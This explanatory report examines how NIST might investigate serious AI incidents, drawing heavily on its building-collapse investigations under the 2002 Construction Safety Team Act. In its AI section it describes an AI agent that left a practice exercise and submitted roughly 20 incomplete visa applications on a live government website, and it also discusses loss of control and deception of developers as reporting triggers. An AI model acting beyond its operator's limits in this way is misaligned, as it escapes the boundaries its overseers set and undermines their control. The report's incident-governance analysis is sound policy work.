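# Investigating serious AI incidents from within a standards agency

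## NIST, technical investigations and serious AI incidents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's measurement and standards agency. It also investigates building failures. A 2002 law lets its teams enter a collapsed or burned building, subpoena evidence and publish their account of the cause, but NIST cannot require anyone to follow its recommendations.

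For artificial intelligence, it is far less settled who investigates when a system does grave harm, and how the findings reach the rules that developers follow. These questions became pressing during 2026 because AI agents (systems that carry out a task by themselves, such as by browsing websites and running code) repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set. NIST is one candidate for this role because of its work on buildings.

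### A measurement agency

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. Its staff maintain the country's references for units such as the second and the kilogram, sell samples of precisely known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments, and publish technical guidance on subjects from concrete to passwords. NIST regulates almost nothing, and has no power over any industry comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground aircraft. Its documents have force only when others require them. For example, federal law requires federal agencies to use NIST's cryptographic standards, and many private companies follow its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework because customers or insurers expect it.

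NIST's AI center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Since autumn 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

According to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan has NIST work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams have standards, procedures and portable equipment suited to AI. Incident response means detecting a failure, containing it and getting systems running again. Explaining why the failure happened is a separate and usually slower job.

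### Technical investigation, liability and enforcement

A technical investigation examines how and why a failure happened in order to prevent another. It does not assign blame or award damages. The best-known American examples are the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) investigations of plane crashes.

Suppose a parking garage collapses. Prosecutors will look for a crime, which they must prove beyond reasonable doubt. If every engineer in the region had been making the same honest mistake about the strength of a joint, there was probably no crime and the prosecutors will close the case, even though that mistake is the most useful thing anyone could learn from the collapse. The victims' lawyers will look for a party who can pay. A lawsuit can force documents into the open, but most suits settle before anyone has had to prove what failed first, often on confidential terms. A regulator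 will check whether the garage complied with the rules, which works if the owner broke one. If the garage met the code and still collapsed, the code needs changing, but the regulator has no case.

The owner may also commission a review. AI developers have so far investigated many of their own failures. They have real advantages because they hold the logs, employ the engineers and can run the model again, but they also choose what to examine and what to publish. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, omits the names of the organizations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gives less detail about each case than Anthropic otherwise would. The reasons are decent, but the omissions leave outsiders unable to check the account. An outside evaluator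 with access can check some of what the public cannot. Anthropic gave one such evaluator, METR, access for an earlier review under an initial eight-week agreement.

All these inquiries draw on the same facts, which can discourage companies from being candid. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may lay out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. That information helps anyone trying to prevent a repeat, but it could also help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A company's lawyers know this and will advise caution. In aviation, federal law deals with part of the problem by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of damages suits. NIST has a modest advantage of its own because it cannot fine a company that discloses its failures. That advantage may matter little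 if a prosecutor can later obtain what the engineers said.

### How the United States makes building rules

The United States has no general national building code. Private bodies write model codes, which are complete sets of rules that a government can adopt as law. The International Code Council publishes the main building code, and the National Fire Protection Association publishes widely used fire rules. For details such as how to calculate the wind load on a roof or test a wall's resistance to fire, these codes refer to consensus standards. A committee of interested parties (manufacturers, engineers, builders, public officials) agrees on each standard under set procedures, with public comment and a right of appeal. Model codes and consensus standards are voluntary until a law or a contract requires them. A model code normally becomes mandatory when a state or city adopts it, often with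 amendments and sometimes years after publication.

Before a NIST recommendation becomes binding, someone has to turn it into a proposed change to the code, the proposal has to get through committee hearings and a vote, and states and cities have to adopt the new edition. Builders who object to the cost can fight it at every stage.

AI also has standards committees, but few laws in the United States give their work any force. A partial exception is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A developer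 could presumably meet this requirement while incorporating few of them, but a voluntary NIST standard could become binding on a developer that commits to it in its framework.

### What counts as a serious AI incident

AI failures are harder to classify than building collapses. In the broad sense, a serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, grave harm, or escapes the limits its operator set. Most official definitions are narrower, and they differ from one another. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that most of those written for policy require harm to have occurred, while broader ones also cover harm that could have occurred.

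This section compares four texts. The most recent is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The others are SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026.

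| Text and term | Events it covers | Does it cover events without harm? | Time limit for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident | AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight | Yes | Voluntary guidance |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: control near-miss | An event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one | Yes | Voluntary guidance |
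| SB 53: critical safety incident | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Only in the case of deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Near-misses do not count | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
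| FRONTIER Act bill: critical safety incident | Unauthorized access to model weights; deception of the developer to subvert controls; loss of control of a model; a further trigger that does depend on harm | Yes, under three of four triggers | 72 hours |

The FRONTIER Act bill sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. California's SB 53 uses almost identical figures, but it also requires the harm to result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

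A small event shows how much depends on the choice of definition. In 2026 Anthropic asked a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, and that the model then submitted incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official as saying that there was one application in May and 19 in August, all for non-immigrant visas. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems at any time. Anthropic's own report mentions only a "sensitive form on a real website", and the company judged the real-world impact of this and the other cases in the report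 to be minimal.

The visa form fits the federal definition of a control incident quite well. "Uninstructed" in that definition means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an outsider had planted hidden text on a web page telling the model to file the applications (prompt injection), NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the action as instructed, and the event would not primarily be a control incident. Nobody did that here. The definition also covers implicit limits, so it does not matter whether Anthropic had expressly forbidden the live site. A practice exercise plainly implies that the model should stay in the practice environment. Hoefer reaches the same conclusion.

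Whether the event was "significant" is open to dispute. Someone who thinks that 20 incomplete and unprocessed applications fall short of that could call it a near-miss instead. That reading seems strained, since the model crossed the boundary and submitted the forms. A model that opened the live page but stopped before submitting anything would be a better example of a near-miss.

A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, which government and industry already know how to handle. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. A control incident can also have nothing to do with computer security, as when an agent makes unauthorized financial transactions.

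The first half of the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that endanger the security of a system, which the visa form did not do, by the State Department official's account. The second half is broader and covers violations of law or of acceptable-use policies. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described the batch of incidents Anthropic had disclosed as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Under that description, the visa form might count as a cybersecurity incident even without a break-in.

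NIST's earlier categories, which Raunak and Cihon proposed in May 2026, probably would not have covered this case. The two categories were attacks on AI systems and "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Nobody attacked the model that filed the visa forms, and it is hard to identify anyone it harmed. The October guidance covers such cases because it focuses on the limits the operator had set.

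The visa form incident is far from reportable under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and no published account describes the model deceiving Anthropic in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The reporting requirement may not have applied to the model at all. Cross, writing for a small trade site, calls it "non-frontier", and the State Department official's account neither confirms nor contradicts this. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports of critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

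The clause on model weights in California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death or bodily injury, so if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, that alone would not qualify under the clause. The same theft would be reportable under the FRONTIER Act bill. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition.

The EU definition also excludes the visa form, and more simply than California's does, because the form did no serious harm to anyone's health or property, disrupted no critical infrastructure and infringed no obvious fundamental right. The FRONTIER Act bill is harder to apply. Under the bill, loss of control of a model is a trigger even if nobody gets hurt, and a model that leaves its practice environment for a live government website has arguably escaped its developer's control. On a narrower reading, the phrase covers only a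 model that the developer can no longer stop. The bill's duties also begin at 10^26 training operations, so if Cross is right about the model, they would not apply here either. The visa form falls far below the bill's catastrophic-risk threshold, on which its emergency powers depend.

An investigation team that had to wait for 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage would thus not have investigated the visa form case, and quite possibly no other AI incident for years. This would keep its workload small, but the team would lose the chance to learn from failures while they are still harmless, which the control-incident definition would allow. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near-misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. However, developers run enormous numbers of agents, and many of them will stray from a task in some trivial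 way, so a team would need a severity scale to decide which cases to investigate. The October guidance lists severity scores among the areas for future work.

Even counting the cases is difficult. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and the visa form could count as one, two or twenty. The answer affects more than the statistics. According to the task force's statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, so nobody had any warning from the single application in May before the 19 that followed in August.

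## The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002

NIST investigated building collapses for almost thirty years before it had any right to the evidence. Its engineers saw only what owners, courts and city officials chose to show them. Congress changed this in 2002, after the first federal study of the World Trade Center had problems. Many clauses of the new law address problems in earlier investigations.

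### The Hyatt Regency collapse

On the evening of July 17, 1981, two walkways hanging in the atrium of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City fell on the people below. The National Bureau of Standards, in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), counted 113 dead and 186 injured. The mayor asked the Bureau to find the most probable cause, and its first two engineers arrived four days after the collapse.

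The team needed permission to examine the debris. People had begun to sue, and a court order at first allowed the engineers only to look at the debris, photograph it and measure it. They also wanted to weigh whole spans of walkway and remove pieces of the beams, rods and concrete for destructive testing, which the court allowed only after the litigants had agreed. The walkways turned out to be about 8 percent heavier than the drawings implied, and the Bureau was able to test a beam from the wreckage alongside replicas it had built.

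The Bureau also relied on firms to share documents voluntarily. It sent its requests to the mayor's office, which passed them on to the firms involved. In August the engineers read the steel fabricator's drawings by appointment at the offices of the hotel's owner, who handed the drawings over on September 2. The architect showed the engineers portions of the construction logs. The mayor's office never obtained the original structural calculations, which the engineers particularly wanted.

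Even so, the Bureau established the cause. The walkways rested on steel beams. Steel rods passed through the beams, and a nut and washer under each beam held it up. In the approved design, a single set of long rods ran from the roof and carried both the fourth-floor walkway and the second-floor walkway beneath it. During construction, the fabricator's drawings replaced these with two shorter sets, so that the second-floor walkway hung from the fourth-floor beams instead of from the roof. This roughly doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections. The original design was also too weak, with about 60 percent of the strength that the city's building code implied. The walkways were not unusually crowded when they fell. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying only 31 percent of the load that a connection designed to the code should have been able to bear.

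The Bureau could show that the connection was far too weak. Because the calculations were missing, it could not determine how the designers came to think the connection strong enough, or whether anyone had calculated its strength. Other engineers would have learned a good deal from the answer.

### The 1985 law and the World Trade Center

By 1985 the Bureau had investigated at least six construction failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse* (2021). That year Congress let it begin investigations without a request from local authorities, as long as it consulted them first. The law (15 U.S.C. 281a) is still in force. It covers failures of any structure that the public uses or occupies, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. However, it gave the Bureau no power to enter a site, issue subpoenas or stop anyone from discarding evidence.

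Much of the evidence from the World Trade Center collapse disappeared after September 11, 2001. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was responsible for the first study of the collapse, which the American Society of Civil Engineers carried out. In the House debate of July 2002, printed in the Congressional Record (2002), Representative John Larson said that the team started late, could not stop the recycling of many of the steel beams, waited almost four months for the blueprints, and never saw other important documents. Representative Anthony Weiner, a sponsor of the bill, said in the Congressional Record for September that 80 percent of the steel had been sent for recycling before any expert looked at it. A sponsor's floor speech is not the best source for such a figure, but several other members described the same loss.

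In January 2002 FEMA asked NIST to take over the investigation. NIST had the laboratories but lacked the legal powers. Under the 1985 law, its engineers could only have asked for documents, much as FEMA's team had. Families of the dead, organized as the Skyscraper Safety Campaign, pressed Congress for a stronger law. Representative Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, presented the bill, which was modeled on the NTSB, as the answer to four failures: no agency was in charge, nobody had to start quickly, nobody could compel access to information, and nobody had to keep the public informed.

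The House first passed the bill by 338 votes to 23, and the President signed the *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) on October 1. One section applied the new powers to NIST's existing work on the September 11 attacks. NIST could now subpoena blueprints, but it could not recover steel that had already been melted down.

### When NIST sends a team

The Act allows the Director of NIST to establish a Construction Safety Team after a building failure that caused substantial loss of life or had significant potential to cause it. An office tower that collapses on a Sunday, when nobody is inside, could therefore qualify. Because the Act uses the word "authorized", the Director is never required to establish a team.

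NIST set out how the Director decides in its implementing rule, 15 CFR Part 270, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *National Construction Safety Teams* (2003). The rule gives no number for "substantial" loss of life, which depends on such things as the nature of the event and historical norms. The event has to be one of four kinds:

- a major failure caused by an extreme natural event, such as an earthquake or tornado;
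- a fire that made a building fail or spread beyond it;
- a major failure at well below the load or conditions the building was designed for;
- terrorism, or another event that leads to a presidential disaster declaration.

The Director must also conclude that an investigation will probably produce significant new knowledge or recommendations for the building codes. Other considerations include whether NIST has the money and staff, whether the cause is already obvious, and whether local investigators could do the work just as well.

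NIST might therefore send a team to a puzzling collapse but not to a deadlier one with an obvious cause. This seems a sensible way for a small agency to ration its effort, although it would be hard to explain to the victims' families. NIST expected to send a team about once a year or less, and in practice has sent one less than once a year. According to NIST's *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?*, it had completed three investigations under the Act by January 2023 and had two more under way.

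Money is part of the reason for caution. The committee's bill would have authorized $25 million a year for three years. Boehlert had this changed to "such sums as may be necessary", because nobody could predict how many buildings would fail. The final Act contains neither provision. It lets NIST use funds authorized by other laws, so a large investigation competes for money with the rest of the agency's work unless Congress funds it separately.

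The Act requires the Director to establish and deploy a team within 48 hours "to the maximum extent practicable", a weaker requirement than supporters described when they told the House that NIST would have to respond within 48 hours. Under the rule, NIST can first send people to look at the site, within a few hours if possible, with or without establishing a team. The Act gives powers of entry and inspection only to teams and the people supporting them, so anyone sent before a team exists needs permission to enter and inspect the site. Once the Director establishes a team, the team must publish a report, even if the investigation ends after the first visit.

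Each team must include at least one NIST employee and some outside experts, who may come from companies, universities, professional bodies or other parts of government. Under the rule, a NIST employee must lead the team. The rule provides for five or fewer members for a narrow question and twenty or more for a broad one, with specialists in evacuation and human behavior as well as engineers. Outside members count as federal contractors, which Boehlert said would shield them from liability. This protection matters because an engineer's conclusions could ruin another firm. NIST addresses outside members' conflicts of interest in their contracts.

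### Getting and keeping the evidence

Team members who show their credentials and a written notice may enter the property where the building failed and any other property, such as a scrapyard, that holds the building's components or materials. They can inspect records during reasonable hours, test materials and take evidence away. If an owner refuses entry, NIST can ask the Justice Department to seek a warrant.

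Under the rule, only the Director can sign a subpoena, and only with the agreement of the Commerce Department's General Counsel. The lead investigator first asks for the evidence in writing and negotiates with anyone who objects. If the talks fail, the Director issues a subpoena. The Director can skip the first steps if the lead investigator shows in writing that evidence may be destroyed or that a witness may become unavailable. A similar exception applies to entering property. After the World Trade Center collapse, NIST had strong reason to include these exceptions.

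NIST cannot enforce a subpoena by itself. If someone ignores one, the Attorney General may sue in a federal district court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The committee's bill would have let the Director go to court directly, but Boehlert's amendment, which he had negotiated with the White House, gave that role to the Attorney General. Enforcement therefore depends on the Justice Department's willingness to take the case. This is a weakness in principle, though a company would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

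The team must preserve evidence as far as feasible and must not interfere with search and rescue. The rule requires secure storage and a record of where each item came from and who has held it since. Outside experts must pass original evidence to NIST as soon as practicable, so that it is not scattered among university laboratories and consultants' offices.

### Who goes first

A large collapse attracts several inquiries at once, and they all want the same debris. The Act and the rule rank them as follows.

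| Other proceeding | Who has priority |
|---|---|
| Investigation by another federal agency | The team |
| NTSB investigation | The NTSB |
| Possible crime, once the Attorney General notifies NIST | Law enforcement |
| State or local criminal investigation | Law enforcement, under NIST's rule |
| Civil suit | The team, since August 2022 |

The Act does not define "priority". The term presumably means the first claim to the site and the evidence, because a team that loses priority may continue its own investigation.

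The exception for crimes is broader than the committee first proposed. Its bill required NIST to step back only if someone might have intended the building to fail. Boehlert's amendment removed the words about intent, so criminal negligence is enough to trigger the exception. The implementing rule goes further, requiring NIST to give way whenever state or local authorities open a criminal investigation, whether or not the Attorney General has said anything. Since state prosecutors would normally handle a death caused by a careless builder, the rule may matter more in practice than the clause in the Act.

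Congress extended the team's priority to civil suits a little over a year after the condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida. Under the amended text, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Commerce and Trade*, teams must also cooperate with litigants where practicable, as long as this does not compromise the investigation or the evidence. Such a clause would have given the Bureau a strong argument in 1981 for weighing the walkways without waiting for every litigant to agree. As of July 2026, NIST's own rule still gave teams priority only over other federal agencies. The statute prevails over the rule, but a lawyer who consulted only the rule would not know that the priority also covers civil suits.

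### Briefings, reports and follow-up

Representative Ralph Hall told the House that citizen groups had grown angry and suspicious because officials held no public briefings on the first World Trade Center study. The Act therefore requires regular briefings during an investigation and a final one after the report. NIST briefs the public mainly through its website and at open meetings of its advisory committee. NIST may also hold public hearings and subpoena witnesses to testify.

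The report must give the likely technical cause and any recommendations on codes, evacuation, emergency response and further research. It is due within 90 days of the end of the investigation, but the Act does not limit how long the investigation can take. Under the rule, investigations are expected to take anywhere from a few months to a few years, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2021 that earlier ones under the Act had taken two years or more. Legal powers get investigators better evidence but do not necessarily make them faster. The Bureau had no such powers when it investigated the Hyatt Regency collapse, yet it announced its findings seven months after the collapse, as the Kansas City outlet Flatland recounts. The comparison is a little unfair, since two walkways are much simpler than a skyscraper, their wreckage survived, and a television crew had filmed one of them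 minutes before it fell.

NIST's duties continue after the report comes out. It must review the recommendations, carry out or encourage the research they call for, promote their adoption within the federal government and encourage everyone else to adopt them. Each February the Director must tell Congress how far recipients have implemented the recommendations of the previous fiscal year. This part of the Act suits a standards agency. According to NIST, its researchers are active in many of the bodies that develop standards, and their work typically supplies the technical basis for new ones. The investigators' colleagues may therefore already sit on the committee that considers a recommendation.

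The same closeness could be awkward, because if a building meets a standard based on NIST's research and then collapses, NIST will be examining its own earlier advice. The advisory committee offers some protection against this. NIST gives the committee's maximum size as 10 members on one page and 12 on another, and expects members to have distinguished records and a reputation for independence. The committee reviews NIST's procedures and the teams' reports. The Director sets up the committee, which limits its independence, but the law requires it to report directly to Congress every January, evaluating the teams and assessing what has happened to their recommendations.

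### Three limits

NIST does not make findings of fault. Under the rule, it does not determine whether a crime caused the failure, whether the building violated a code, or who was culpable, because other authorities enforce those laws. This limit also makes it easier for witnesses to be candid, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. The Bureau concluded in 1982 that the Hyatt Regency connections did not satisfy the Kansas City Building Code. Read literally, the rule would forbid that conclusion today. Yet an engineer can hardly explain why a connection failed without comparing its strength with what the code required. A team can presumably still report the shortfall if it leaves the legal consequences to others.

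The second limit comes from the 1985 law, which the 2002 Act extended to the teams' investigations. Nobody may use any part of a report in a suit for damages arising from a matter that the report mentions. The likely purpose is to keep each side's lawyers from fighting over every sentence of the draft in preparation for trial. The rule applies the same bar to information that outside participants create during an investigation. The statute does not cover the underlying evidence, so a plaintiff's expert can still test the same beam and tell a jury what happened. The bar also does not apply to criminal trials, and under the rule NIST will pass any evidence of a crime to law enforcement.

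Finally, NIST cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations. On the day of the House vote, the Office of Management and Budget's *H.R. 4687* (2002) tied the administration's support to amendments that would keep NIST out of "an inappropriate regulatory role". One clause of Boehlert's amendment denies NIST any authority to require the adoption of codes, and another requires it to promote its recommendations through the existing procedures. The restriction fits the American system of model codes. It may also help NIST on the code committees, where other members might be warier of a colleague who could overrule them. But a code body can ignore a recommendation, and the Act does not even require it to reply.

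### Confidential and volunteered information

By default, the Act lets anyone request a copy of the records that a team received, at reasonable cost. But NIST does not have to release anything until the report is out, and even then it can withhold material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, such as trade secrets. Congress left NIST free to disclose these materials, but under the rule, NIST will not release them.

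The Act also imposes an outright ban on releasing information if the Director finds that disclosure might jeopardize public safety. The word "might" makes this test easy to meet, and the ban can prevent outside engineers from checking a team's work.

The Act protects volunteered safety information from disclosure if it is not directly related to the failure under investigation and the Director finds that disclosing it would discourage people from volunteering that type of information. Suppose a team is investigating a hotel collapse and a steel fabricator volunteers that it used the same doubtful connection in a dozen other hotels. NIST could keep that secret. If the fabricator instead volunteers what it knew about the connection that broke, this clause does not protect the statement, and the public may be able to obtain it once the report is published. The Act therefore encourages companies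 to volunteer information about risks elsewhere, but relies mainly on subpoenas for information about the failure under investigation.

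## The World Trade Center investigation, 2002 to 2008

The World Trade Center investigation was the first under the Act, although NIST announced it on August 21, 2002, about six weeks before the President signed the law. It covered the collapse of the two 110-story towers and, later the same day, of Building 7, a 47-story office building next to them. Congress provided $16 million. In NIST's *20 Years Later*, the lead investigator, S. Shyam Sunder, recalls a team of more than 200 people, about 85 of them from NIST, who produced 47 reports totaling about 11,000 pages. The final report on the towers came out in October 2005 and the one on Building 7 in November 2008.

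### The evidence

Salvage crews were still cutting up the steel for scrap when Manning published *$elling Out the Investigation*, an editorial in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*. Manning asked whether anyone had thrown away the locked doors from the Triangle Shirtwaist fire, which killed garment workers in New York in 1911. Structural engineers' societies had set aside some of the steel, and NIST had begun storing it at its Maryland headquarters before it opened its own investigation.

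The collection held 236 pieces, well under 1 percent of the towers' steel. Fabricators had stamped or painted numbers on many of the columns and wall panels, and engineers could use the surviving numbers to work out where a piece had stood. They identified panels that the nose and fuselage of the first plane had struck.

Because it had so little steel, NIST relied heavily on images, gathering nearly 7,000 photographs by at least 185 photographers and more than 150 hours of video. The team used these to follow the fires around each building and to see the walls bending before they gave way. Interviewers also spoke to more than 1,000 survivors and 116 emergency responders.

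NIST relied mostly on cooperation to get documents. It obtained records from the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the towers, and from the leaseholder, the city, insurers, tenants, airlines and others. According to NIST's *Final Report on the Collapse of the World Trade Center Towers* (2005), a substantial portion of the evidence came under nondisclosure agreements. Even with the drawings, NIST could not verify how the towers had actually been built or later altered.

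Some people close to the investigation thought NIST had not pressed hard enough for evidence. Their complaints appear in the House Committee on Science's *The Investigation of the World Trade Center Collapse* (2006), the printed record of an October 2005 hearing. Glenn Corbett, a fire scientist on NIST's advisory committee, testified that the agency had been "reluctant" to use its subpoena power, probably in part because of advice from its lawyers. Sally Regenhard, who led the Skyscraper Safety Campaign and whose son, a firefighter, died in the attack, said the Port Authority handed over its building plans only after a front-page article in the *New York Times*.

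Regenhard also objected that NIST had hired the towers' chief structural engineer when it should have been investigating his work. NIST lists his firm, Leslie E. Robertson Associates, among its contractors. Robertson probably knew the structure better than anyone alive, but he also had a stake in what the investigation concluded.

### From test fires to a simulated collapse

NIST could not repeat the collapse of a skyscraper, so it reconstructed the collapses on computers and used laboratory tests to check parts of the reconstruction. By contrast, a developer can often run an AI model again.

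NIST first tested the strength of the recovered steel and found that its quality matched the original specifications, which made weak steel an unlikely explanation. Next, the team burned mock-ups of the towers' offices, starting with one workstation and then three together. In some tests they broke up the furniture beforehand, as the impact would have done. They compared the heat from these fires with the predictions of NIST's fire model.

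Other tests exposed steel bars, columns and floor trusses to fire, with and without spray-on fireproofing. Trusses are light frameworks of steel bars, and in the towers they held up the concrete floors. The team compared the steel's temperature with the heating model's predictions.

NIST also commissioned four standard fire tests of the towers' floor system. The floors earned ratings of three-quarters of an hour to two hours, depending on the insulation and the test conditions. A floor can reach the limit of its rating by getting too hot, even if it has not collapsed, and all four floors carried their full design load for more than two hours. Both towers fell in less than two hours, so the failure of an undamaged floor in an ordinary fire did not seem enough to explain the collapses.

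The full reconstruction of each tower linked four simulations, with the results of each feeding into the next:

1. The plane enters the building, spreads its fuel, and damages columns, floors, walls, furniture and insulation.
2. The fires burn and move across several floors.
3. The heat reaches the steel and weakens it.
4. The damaged, heated structure sags and shifts its load until it starts to collapse.

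A complete simulation of one tower took about two months, so NIST could not try thousands of possibilities. It did not know the exact speed of the planes, the layout of every office or how much insulation had come off. It identified the inputs that mattered most and ran two full cases for each tower, one using middle estimates and the other assuming more severe damage. NIST based its account on the more severe cases, which matched the photographs better.

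The investigators also adjusted some inputs, within limits they considered physically realistic, to match what people had seen and photographed. For example, they fed the observed window breakage into the fire model and adjusted how hard the sagging floors pulled on the walls. This is a reasonable way to reconstruct a one-time event, but the final match with the photographs is less impressive than if the model had predicted them unaided. The match shows that NIST's explanation can account for the evidence, but it does less to rule out a rival explanation that might have fitted after similar adjustments.

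### Why the buildings fell

Each tower had closely spaced steel columns around the outside and a cluster of heavier columns in the core, with floors spanning the gap between them. A framework at the top, the hat truss, tied the core to the outer walls. When the planes cut through some of the columns, the rest of the structure carried their load, and both towers stayed up at first.

According to NIST, the planes also knocked insulation off the steel, and the fires then heated the bare metal. In the North Tower, the core weakened and the floors on the south side sagged. The sagging floors pulled the hot outer columns inward until they buckled. Neighboring columns could not carry the extra load, and the top of the building tilted south and began to fall, 102 minutes after the plane hit. According to a *New York Times* article that the House Committee on Science reprinted, a photograph taken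 a few minutes before the collapse showed columns 55 inches out of line.

The South Tower failed in much the same way along its east side, but after only 56 minutes. The plane had done more damage to the tower's core, and fires burned steadily from early on along the east side, where much of the insulation was missing.

NIST concluded that the towers would probably have survived both the impact and the fires if the insulation had stayed largely in place. It also thought that a similar fire without the impact damage would probably not have brought either tower down. Its analysis mostly stops once each collapse became inevitable, and covers little of how the rest of the building broke up as it fell.

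No plane hit Building 7. Debris from the North Tower started fires there, and the sprinklers on the lower floors had no water because the collapse had damaged the city's mains. NIST's *Final Report on the Collapse of World Trade Center Building 7* (2008) attributes the building's collapse to thermal expansion. Heat expanded the long floor beams, which pushed a girder off its support at Column 79, deep inside the building. The floor above the girder fell and took several lower floors with it. This left Column 79 without sideways support over nine stories, and it buckled. The failure then spread to the rest of the building.

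The WTC 7 finding arguably mattered more to ordinary building owners than the findings about the towers. FacilitiesNet's *NIST Releases Report on WTC 7 Collapse, Completes Investigation of WTC Buildings* notes that the fires were uncontrolled but otherwise similar to fires in other tall buildings. An owner can reasonably decline to design for a hijacked airliner, but it is harder to dismiss the risk of an office fire when the sprinklers aren't working.

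NIST found no evidence that explosives brought down the towers, although some people believe they did. Photographs and videos show the collapses starting at the burning floors that the planes had hit. Route Fifty's *Computer modeling confirms cause of 9/11 building collapse* (2008) reports that NIST also ruled out explosives in Building 7.

### Who got out

NIST had to study the evacuation as well as the structure. It estimated that 17,400 people were in the towers when the first plane hit, and that about 87 percent of them escaped. Of those below the floors of impact, 99 percent escaped.

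For people above the impact, survival depended almost entirely on the stairs. In the North Tower, the three stairwells were about 70 feet apart where the plane hit, and it destroyed all of them, trapping 1,355 people. In the South Tower, they were about 200 feet apart at the height of the impact. One remained barely passable, and 18 people from the impact zone or above escaped through it.

The towers were only a third to a half full on the morning of the attacks. NIST estimated that if each had held 20,000 people, a full evacuation would have taken more than three hours and about 14,000 people might have died. Building codes at the time required stairs sized for the people on a single floor, because the usual plan in a fire was to move only the people near it.

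NIST also found that New York City's code would have required a fourth stairwell in each tower, because of the restaurant at the top of one and the observation deck on the other. The Port Authority was exempt from the city's code but had promised to meet or exceed it. A spokesman said its engineers believed the finding was mistaken. NIST officially took no position on whether the towers complied with any code, but when it had the evidence, it reported whether the design met a particular requirement. Regenhard wanted NIST to go much further and examine how the exemption had affected the design and the outcome.

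### Thirty recommendations, few of them ready to use

NIST made 30 recommendations after studying the towers and identified 37 codes, standards, guidelines or regulations that they affected. The Building 7 report repeated many of the recommendations and added one about designing for severe fires when sprinklers fail, with particular attention to thermal expansion.

At the 2005 hearing, hardly anyone thought the recommendations were specific enough. One recommendation was to prevent "progressive collapse", in which the failure of one part brings down others, through new standards and design tools, but it did not specify what those standards should require. Another was that a building should survive an uncontrolled fire until the fuel burned out. Anthony Weiner, who had sponsored the Act with Boehlert, complained that New York City was rewriting its code and could not find a usable standard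 in the report. Henry Green, president of the International Code Council, said that code committees could not adopt the recommendations as written.

NIST's director, William Jeffrey, replied that the agency had deliberately described the performance it wanted and left the method open. Manufacturers could then compete to find a solution, and the code committees could weigh costs and decide which buildings to cover. Jeffrey also thought overly detailed proposals were more likely to fail. He may have been right, but someone still had to write the code language, and NIST hired the National Institute of Building Sciences to convene an expert panel to do it only when the investigation of the towers was almost over. Corbett thought some of the proposals were obvious enough to have gone forward a year and a half earlier.

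The next deadline for proposals was March 24, 2006. James Harris, who had chaired a major standards committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers, warned the House Committee on Science to expect a long wait. He said it took about 25 years to get existing knowledge into the codes after an earthquake damaged modern buildings in California in 1971. He also advised NIST not to bypass the standards committees, because affected groups might react badly to changes they had not agreed to.

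The first changes came much faster than that. The 2009 edition of the International Building Code included these four:

| Change | Where it applied | Related problem in the towers |
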